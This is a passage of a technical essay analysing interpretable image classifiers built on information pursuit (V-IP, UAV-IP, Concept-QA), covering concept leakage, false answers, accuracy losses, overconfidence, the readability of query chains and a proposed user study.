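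The end of the chain is more revealing than the mistake about water. V-IP ruled out the hammerhead after asking about a hard, spiny shell, a neck extending from the body, and small, beady eyes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe all of these as characteristics of a hammerhead, but no shark has a shell or a neck like that. The true answer to both of those questions is no for all three sharks, so it would not help tell them apart.

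Perhaps only the question about the eyes helped. If the question about the shell or the neck also helped, Concept-QA must answer it differently for hammerheads, possibly because of their unusual outline. An answer about a shell would then carry information about the shark that has little to do with shells. V-IP finally chose the great white over the tiger shark by asking about a stocky body, a reason that a person could check.

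### The jellyfish that was an anemone and a UFO

Kolek and colleagues' jellyfish chain is similar, and its answers are thresholded CLIP scores. The false yes to "anemone" left the jellyfish and the sea anemone as the main candidates, and the yes to "UFO" then made the jellyfish much more likely. A no to "gray and brown fur" removed the small remaining probability of a sea lion, and a no to "insect or slug" removed that of a chambered nautilus.

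The last step has the same problem as the shark's shell example. A nautilus is neither an insect nor a slug, so a correct answer of no can't be evidence against the nautilus label. The question is useful only if CLIP's answer tends to be yes for pictures of nautiluses.

Whether this chain explains the prediction depends on how "anemone: yes" is interpreted. In the predictor, it means that CLIP's rescaled score for the word exceeded 0.5, which is true, but a reader would take it to mean that the picture shows an anemone, which is false. Suppose CLIP gives a yes for 90% of anemone pictures and 60% of jellyfish pictures. The predictor then treats a yes as weak evidence, favouring an anemone over a jellyfish by 1.5 to 1. A reader who takes the words literally would rule out the jellyfish and not understand why the program predicted one.

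So the chain accurately records what the predictor used, even though it describes the picture wrongly. In one respect this is still better than a black-box model, because anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the answer is false and correct it. It is harder to notice when a true answer is based on the wrong evidence. If a model calls a belly yellow because it recognised the head, a reader who checks the photograph will find a yellow belly and trust the chain more.

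### Skipping unreliable answers

The main attempt to deal with false answers comes from medical imaging. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2025) builds on how doctors treat ambiguous findings. If it is unclear whether a skin lesion has a blue-whitish veil, a dermatologist may rely on clearer features. Standard V-IP can learn that the answering model is unreliable about veils in general, but it can't detect that the veil is hard to judge in a particular image.

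Their method, UAV-IP, estimates the uncertainty of every answer and gives the querier a mask marking the questions it should skip. The first of the two estimates they tried is the entropy of the answering model's output, with a limit of 0.95 bits. This limit is lenient because it excludes an answer only when the model's probability of yes is between about 37% and 63%.

The second estimate uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random. If p is the probability of yes in one run, the total uncertainty is

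average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term measures how ambiguous the answer is within each run, and the second measures how much the runs disagree. For two runs with p = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the terms are 0.17 and 0.04, which add up to 0.21. The sum always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability, here 0.7. An answer therefore counts as uncertain under both estimates when its probability is close to one half. In practice, the second estimate differs in using an average over many runs and a limit set on validation data.

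To check whether uncertainty identifies false answers, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. When they measured uncertainty with dropout, the figure was 95.8% on PH2, 92.3% on SkinCon, 91.0% on BrEaST and 84.6% on Derm7pt. With entropy, it was lower on all four datasets, and only 71.3% on BrEaST. Uncertainty therefore helps identify wrong answers, but some have low uncertainty and pass through the mask.

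The next table compares standard V-IP with the dropout version of UAV-IP. BrEaST contains breast ultrasound images, and the other three datasets contain skin images. AUC measures how well the predicted probabilities rank the cases, where 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. All figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

| | Images | Concepts | Accuracy | AUC | Questions asked |
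|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | 8 | 88.0% → 92.1% | 89.8% → 95.4% | 7.96 → 6.29 |
| Derm7pt | 827 | 38 | 81.8% → 83.5% | 87.9% → 90.0% | 26.81 → 23.65 |
| BrEaST | 256 | 7 | 87.6% → 88.1% | 94.3% → 95.1% | 6.25 → 6.57 |
| SkinCon | 3,230 | 22 | 74.8% → 75.8% | 65.3% → 73.5% | 17.89 → 14.89 |

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues summarise this as an average AUC improvement of about 3.2% with explanations that are 20% more concise. The figures in their table give a larger average AUC gain, 4.2 points, but chains that are only 11% shorter on average. The reduction reaches 20% only on PH2, and the chains get slightly longer on BrEaST. The accuracy gains on PH2 and BrEaST are smaller than the standard deviation of V-IP's results. The F1 score fell from 81.4% to 77.1% on Derm7pt and from 67.4% to 65.8% on SkinCon.

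They also grouped the BrEaST cases by the number of wrong answers. The two methods performed about equally on cases with few wrong answers, and UAV-IP performed clearly better on cases with two or more. This supports their explanation that the gains come from avoiding false answers.

A revised version of the paper adds a second method, IUAV-IP, which uses the uncertainty estimates to guide the querier. A training penalty, which requires true concept labels, steers the querier toward reliable questions, and a modified stopping rule determines when the chain ends. On Derm7pt, accuracy reached 90.4% with 23.5 questions. The penalty alone gave 81.3% and the stopping rule alone 84.7%, so most of the gain came from combining them. On OAI, a collection of knee X-rays with ten concepts, skipping uncertain answers gave 51.3% accuracy, slightly below the 52.6% for a program that used all ten answers.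 IUAV-IP reached 60.2% with about seven answers.

### The cost of letting the querier see more

The argument from construction only partly applies to both methods, because the querier's choice no longer depends on the history alone. It also depends on uncertainty estimates, which come from the picture and cover questions the program hasn't asked yet. The choice can therefore carry information about the picture that the answers don't contain.

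Suppose melanomas and harmless moles are equally common, and the program normally asks about a blue-whitish veil first but skips that question when the veil is too uncertain to judge. If this happens in 60% of melanomas and 20% of moles, a chain that starts with a different question implies a 75% probability of melanoma before the program has received any answer. A predictor trained together with this querier can learn to use that clue, and a reader of the chain wouldn't see that it had.

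The Derm7pt results are consistent with such an effect. V-IP was right in 81.2% of cases when it used all 38 answers, while IUAV-IP was right in 90.4% with fewer than 24. If both draw on the same answers and the choice of questions adds nothing, fewer than 24 answers can't contain more information than all 38. With only 827 images, a predictor may learn better when it gets fewer distracting answers. But the choice of questions also gives the predictor information about which answers are reliable, and perhaps about the diagnosis. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. The check that Jethani and colleagues devised would help. It would score the finished chains with a predictor trained only on randomly selected questions, to see how much of the nine-point gain remains.

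The same caution applies to the best-case comparison, which uses the true labels to remove every false answer. This raised accuracy from 81.2% to 92.3% on Derm7pt and from 52.6% to 71.8% on the knee X-rays, which suggests that false answers lower accuracy considerably. However, because answers are removed only when they are false, the predictor can sometimes infer the true answer from a missing one, and part of the improvement may come from this.

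Even a perfect mask would not solve the yellow belly problem. A model that infers the belly's color from the head can be both confident and correct, so its answer would pass any uncertainty test.

### Interventions on the answering model

To find out what an answer rests on, one has to change the picture and see whether the answer changes with it. For a model that answers "Does the bird have a yellow belly?", the two explanations predict different results:

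| Change | If the model uses the belly | If the model recognises the species |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour only the belly | The answer changes | The answer usually stays the same |
| Recolour the head and back | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes |
| Cover the belly | The model becomes uncertain | The answer stays the same |
| Show species absent from training | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls |

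The edited pictures must look natural, or the test has the same weakness as blurring parts of a photograph. A useful control is an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the picture, such as a branch. The last test avoids the problem of unnatural edits because it needs only new photographs, though unfamiliar species may also be harder for other reasons.

Testing for leakage requires a different method, which compares pictures with the same true answer. For the sharks, one could ask Concept-QA whether the animal has a hard, spiny shell in a few hundred pictures of each species and count how often it answers yes. The true answer is always no, so any consistent difference between the species is leakage. People could supply the true answers for less obvious queries. At the 2.4 seconds per answer reported for Concept-QA's evaluation, checking 100 chains of 25 answers would take about 100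 minutes.

One should also check whether the edits change the predicted class. If recolouring the belly changes the answer about the belly, and that answer changes the prediction, the belly was a real reason for the prediction. If recolouring the head changes the prediction by changing the answer about the belly, the chain gives the wrong part of the bird as a reason. Results will probably differ between queries, because a large patch of colour is easier to detect directly than the shape of a bill. One could then print each query's test results beside its answer, so that readers know which answers to trust.

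## Chain length, accuracy and use to human readers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite Occam's razor to prefer the shorter of two explanations that reach the same accuracy. Papers on information pursuit therefore usually report the average number of questions alongside the accuracy. Neither figure measures whether a person can do anything useful with the chain.

### Where the accuracy goes

A program that predicts from a chain can lose accuracy in two main ways. It may stop before it has all the useful answers, or the complete set of answers may contain less information about the class than the picture does.

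In their 2023 results for V-IP, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report 75.2% accuracy on the bird dataset after an average of 18.8 questions and 76.3% with all 312 answers. An ordinary network trained on the 312 answers also reached 76.3%, while a network given the photographs reached 82.7%. Stopping early therefore lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and replacing the photographs with answers lowered it by 6.4.

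The next table gives the same calculation for other datasets, with losses in percentage points. "Training" is the difference in accuracy between V-IP's predictor and an ordinary network when both receive every answer. The three losses add up to the gap between the chain and the black-box model.

| | Average chain | Accuracy of the chain | Lost by stopping early | Lost in training | Lost through the query set | Black-box model on the image |
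|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.8 | 75.2% | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 6.3 | 97.1% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| KMNIST | 20.3 | 91.6% | 4.2 | −0.7 | 3.7 | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.4 | 87.2% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | 93.6% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 75.2% | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 79.8% |

The query set accounts for most of the accuracy lost on birds and clothing. On Fashion-MNIST, asking more questions can't make up for the missing grey tones, and using all 676 patches adds only 0.4 points.

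On MNIST, most of the loss in accuracy comes from stopping early. This lowers accuracy by two percentage points, which more than triples the number of errors on the 10,000 test pictures, from 90 to 290. The black-box model makes about 20 errors.

The query set doesn't reduce accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets because its 49 overlapping colour patches of 8 × 8 pixels cover every pixel of a 32 × 32 image, so a network with all the answers has the original photograph. However, an average chain covers up to 61% of the picture on CIFAR-10 and up to 80% on CIFAR-100. When a chain covers 80% of the picture, a reader learns little about which part mattered to the prediction.

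The split is approximate. Most of the black-box figures come from other papers, whose networks differ in design, and the column for the query set includes the effect of that difference. On birds, it also includes the effect of mistakes by the network that answers the questions. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck model reached 80.1% with just 112 attributes, so using a vocabulary of bird attributes doesn't have to lower accuracy by six points. However, joint training also gives the concept values more opportunity to leak information about the species.

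### Concepts from a language model

The 2024 experiments with Concept-QA allow a fairer comparison because the black-box model can use the same image vectors as the program that answers the questions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared V-IP with a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors. They also cite results for a vision transformer of the same size trained to classify the images in each dataset.

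| | Average chain | Accuracy of the chain | With all answers | Linear classifier on the same vectors | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3 | 77.3% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 91.9% |
| Birds | 24.7 | 67.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet | 49.6 | 68.2% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 84.2% |
| Places365 | 32.1 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 58.2% |

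They describe V-IP's accuracy as close to that of the vision-only models, except on birds. This is fair for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet V-IP is 12 points less accurate than a linear classifier that uses the same vectors. Stopping early accounts for 5.6 of those points, and replacing the vectors with yes/no answers accounts for the other 6.4. On birds, replacing the vectors lowers accuracy by 9.2 points, more than twice as much as stopping early does.

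When a language model replaced the human-made list in the bird tests, the chains grew from 18.8 questions to 24.7 and accuracy fell from 75.2% to 67.0%. The two systems also use different image networks, so the change of list may not explain the whole difference.

The average of 5.5 questions on CIFAR-10 probably leaves out the questions that only confirmed that the program could stop. The stopping rule requires four questions in a row that barely lower the entropy. If the average included those four, only 1.5 questions would remain to tell ten classes apart, and even a perfect strategy needs more than three.

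### The price of readable questions

Kolek and colleagues (ICCV 2025) plotted accuracy at fixed numbers of questions on six datasets. Their black-box baseline is a small network trained on the same CLIP vectors. On all six, learned questions came closer to this baseline's accuracy than a language model's questions did, but a gap remained. They argue that closing the gap will require a model that answers the questions more accurately than CLIP.

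They also measured how much accuracy they gave up to keep the questions readable. Normally each learned vector must stand for an existing phrase. When they dropped this requirement, a question could be any direction in CLIP's space, including one that no phrase describes. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100, 3.0 on birds, 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.9 on both RIVAL-10 and ImageNet-100, but fell by 0.3 on cars.

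On four of the six datasets, making questions clear by requiring phrases lowered accuracy less than making answers clear by requiring yes or no, which lowered it by up to 7.3 points. The two losses can't be added, because Kolek and colleagues removed one requirement at a time and retrained the system after each removal.

The number of questions needed for a given accuracy varies widely between systems. Using CLIP's yes/no answers, Kolek and colleagues' program reached 74.5% accuracy on birds with 100 questions. The 2023 system reached 75.2% with fewer than 19, using a network trained to recognise bird attributes. On CIFAR-100, Kolek and colleagues' program reached 75.2% with 50 questions, while V-IP with Concept-QA reached 77.3% with an average of 21.3, even though it used a smaller version of CLIP.

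Part of this difference comes from the stopping rule. With a fixed budget, the program asks the same number of questions about every picture, while a variable length lets it stop early on easy ones. The rest probably comes from Concept-QA's more accurate answers or from concept leakage, which shortens a chain without helping the reader.

### An ordinary decision tree with the same questions

An advantage of a small decision tree over information pursuit is that someone can inspect every possible path before the program classifies any pictures. The full tree that information pursuit follows is usually far too large for this.

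In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared G-IP with trees built by CART, a standard algorithm, from the same questions.

| | Birds | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 68.8% | 90.2% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 63.0% |
| G-IP | 76.7% | 96.8% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| G-IP's model with all answers | 76.8% | 99.1% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 71.7% |

The tree is 4.8 to 13 points less accurate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to *data fragmentation*, the problem described earlier in which branches keep too few training pictures.

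With so few pictures, a useless question can seem useful by chance. Suppose a branch contains four photographs of one species and four of another, and 300 questions remain, all unrelated to the difference between the species. If each answer is like a coin toss, each question has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two species perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the 300 does so is about 90%. The tree would then use that question, and its next prediction on that branch would be a guess.

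G-IP avoids this by using all the training pictures, and it can also handle a wrong answer better. A tree sends the picture down a single branch, so it can allow for a common mistake only if enough training pictures with the same mistake reached that branch. G-IP keeps a probability for every species, so later answers can make a species likely again after an early mistake lowered its probability.

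On the bird dataset, G-IP asked an average of 14.7 questions and came within 0.1 points of the accuracy it had when given all the answers. Its chains were shorter than V-IP's and its predictions slightly more accurate, consistent with its larger area under the curve on that dataset.

Random forests are often much more accurate than a single tree, but they combine the predictions of many trees, so a reader can't follow a single path to understand the prediction.

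### When 99% confidence means 87%

The posterior beside each answer is one of a chain's main attractions, but it helps a reader only if the probabilities are right. On Fashion-MNIST, V-IP stopped when the leading class reached 99%. If that probability were accurate, about 99% of the predictions that reached it would be correct, but the actual accuracy was 87.2%.

Chains that never reached 99% can't explain much of this shortfall. If the program keeps going until it runs out of questions, such a chain contains all 676 patches. Since the average length is 19.4, at most 3% of chains can be that long, so overall accuracy should be at least 96%. The same calculation gives at least 96% for KMNIST, where actual accuracy was 91.6%. If the program also limited chain length, this argument could be weaker, because more chains might have ended below the threshold.

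This overconfidence probably has two sources. The predictor is a neural network, and neural networks are often too confident on pictures they weren't trained on. The stopping rule makes this worse because it ends the chain the first time the leading class reaches 99%. If the predictor's estimates fluctuate around the correct value, the program will tend to stop when an estimate is too high.

If its probabilities were correct, a program that stops at 99% would lose at most about one point of accuracy by stopping early. On KMNIST it lost 4.2 points, so reducing the overconfidence might recover much of the loss, though the chains would be longer.

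A simple remedy is to check the confidence on pictures that the program hasn't trained on. One could collect the chains that ended at 99% confidence and count how many gave the correct prediction. The program could then print, for example, "chains like this are right 87% of the time", which is more useful to a reader than the raw posterior.

### Why a chain of noes is hard to read

A reader can often understand a "yes" answer without knowing anything about the other classes. For example, "Yellow belly: yes" describes the bird. "Black breast: no" doesn't specify the breast's colour, and readers can see why it supports a Great Crested Flycatcher only if they know that the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole have black breasts.

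A no also tends to rule out less than a yes. Suppose 200 species are equally likely and each question is true of a tenth of the species still possible. A yes to the first question leaves 20 species, but a no leaves 180. Even after 19 noes in a row, about 27 species remain, more than after one yes. No single step in such a chain is a convincing reason for the prediction, and the reader has to keep track of what all the steps have ruled out together.

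Information pursuit normally avoids such questions because splitting the possibilities evenly gains more information. They become common when the list is mostly narrow concepts or the broad questions have run out. In the jellyfish chain described earlier, seven of the eleven answers were no. Of the four yeses, "anemone" was false and "UFO" was true only as a comparison, so only "spaghetti-like strands" and "swims" plainly described the animal. The seven answers shown for the Green Jay, five yeses and two noes, were much easier to read.

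News headlines are the extreme case. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 1,000 questions about single words, but a headline and its short description contain only 8.6 of those words on average. In their example, it took 125 questions to settle on the topic "Travel". They displayed only the 20 that changed the posterior most. For a digit identified from 21 single pixels, they displayed six.

Cutting a chain this way makes it easier to read, but the result is no more sufficient than a bottleneck model's display of its five strongest concepts. The 105 omitted answers may together have mattered more to the prediction than some of the answers shown.

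The average chain length doesn't show how many of the answers are noes or how many are wrong. On birds, V-IP's 18.8 questions can gain an average of at most 7.64 bits in total, or 0.41 bits each. Questions would produce this figure if they nearly always got the same answer, with the rarer one coming up about one time in twelve. Questions with evenly split answers would also produce it if the answering model were wrong about one time in seven. A reader would see a long list of exclusions in the first case and a list with several false statements in the second. Papers could distinguish the two by reporting the share of yeses and the share of wrong answers along with the length.

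Negative answers are also harder for a reader to check. One visible striped wing confirms a yes to "striped wing", but confirming a no means looking at both wings and deciding whether a hidden one counts. A no can mean that the wing is plain, that it is out of view or that the answering model failed to recognise the stripes.

The chain would probably be easier to follow if the program printed which classes each answer made unlikely. It already has the posterior before and after every question, so it could write "black breast: no, which makes the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole unlikely". This would lengthen the text without adding questions, so counting questions would not measure the improvement.

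### What a reader would have to contribute

A less accurate program could still lead to better decisions if a person reviews each prediction and the program's explanations help that person find and correct some of the errors.

For every 1,000 birds, the 2023 version of V-IP makes 248 errors and the black-box model makes 173. If nobody can correct the black-box model, someone reading V-IP's chains would have to fix 75 more errors than they introduce, or 30% of V-IP's errors, to match its accuracy. That seems possible for someone who knows birds. The reader would have to remove 74% of the errors on Fashion-MNIST and 93% on MNIST, but almost anyone can read a handwritten digit without a chain.

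These are the most favourable figures for information pursuit, since people can also catch a black-box model's errors by looking at the picture. The more important figure is how many additional errors the chain helps them catch, which the main experiments in the four papers from 2022 to 2025 don't measure. The researchers interpret example chains themselves and otherwise report accuracy, the number of questions and, in the 2024 paper, how often single answers match their own labels.

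In Branson and colleagues' live trial, newcomers to birding answered questions rather than read explanations. But if people disagree about colours when they answer, someone reading an explanation may also reject a correct answer or accept a false one, even after looking carefully.

User studies of saliency maps or concept lists can't establish whether chains help readers, because a reader of a chain has to follow a sequence of questions and probabilities that change at each step. The order might help people notice where a prediction went wrong, or it might make a wrong prediction more persuasive by making it look like the result of a careful investigation.

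A vision-language model can also explain its answer in fluent prose, which many people would find easier to read than a list of answers. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) argues that this doesn't make models with built-in explanations obsolete. A vision-language model bases its final answer on both the picture and the text it has written, so the text may leave out what decided the answer. A readable explanation can therefore be unfaithful, and a test that only asks people which explanation they like would probably favour the fluent text.

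### An experiment that would compare the three

A useful experiment would measure whether explanations help people make better judgements. Birds are a suitable subject because most people can't name the species themselves and would have to rely on the explanation. Researchers would give all participants a reference sheet with the features of the likely species, then assign each person to one of four groups:

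1. The first group receives the predicted species and the program's confidence, with no explanation.
2. The second receives the same information and a saliency map.
3. The third receives the concepts and contributions from a linear bottleneck model.
4. The fourth receives a query-answer chain with the posterior after each answer.

All the programs should use the same image vectors, and the bottleneck model and V-IP should also use the same concepts and yes/no answers. The researchers would select photographs for which every program predicts the same species with similar confidence. Otherwise, one group might do better simply because its program was more accurate. The predictions would be wrong for half of the photographs.

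Participants would decide whether each prediction is right. Half the predictions would be wrong, so someone who accepts them all would score 50%, and a persuasive but useless explanation couldn't raise the score. The researchers should report rejection rates for wrong and correct predictions separately, and record how long each decision takes.

A second task could test whether people understand how the program reached its prediction. The researchers would change one answer, such as the colour of the breast, and ask participants what the program would predict. For the saliency map, they would cover a region of the photograph and ask the same question. Covering a region isn't equivalent to changing an answer, so the results would be less comparable than those of the first task.

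Testing whether noes make chains harder to read would require changing the answers without changing the information, which researchers could do by reversing some of the questions. "Is the belly patterned? No" and "Is the belly plain? Yes" rule out the same species. One group could read a chain with mostly yeses, and another could read an equivalent chain of the same length with mostly noes. Comparing chains of 6 and 18 questions would then show how much length matters by itself.

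The study would need about 350 independent judgements in each of its two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct judgements. Several judgements by the same person aren't independent, so 35 people per group judging ten birds each would not be enough.
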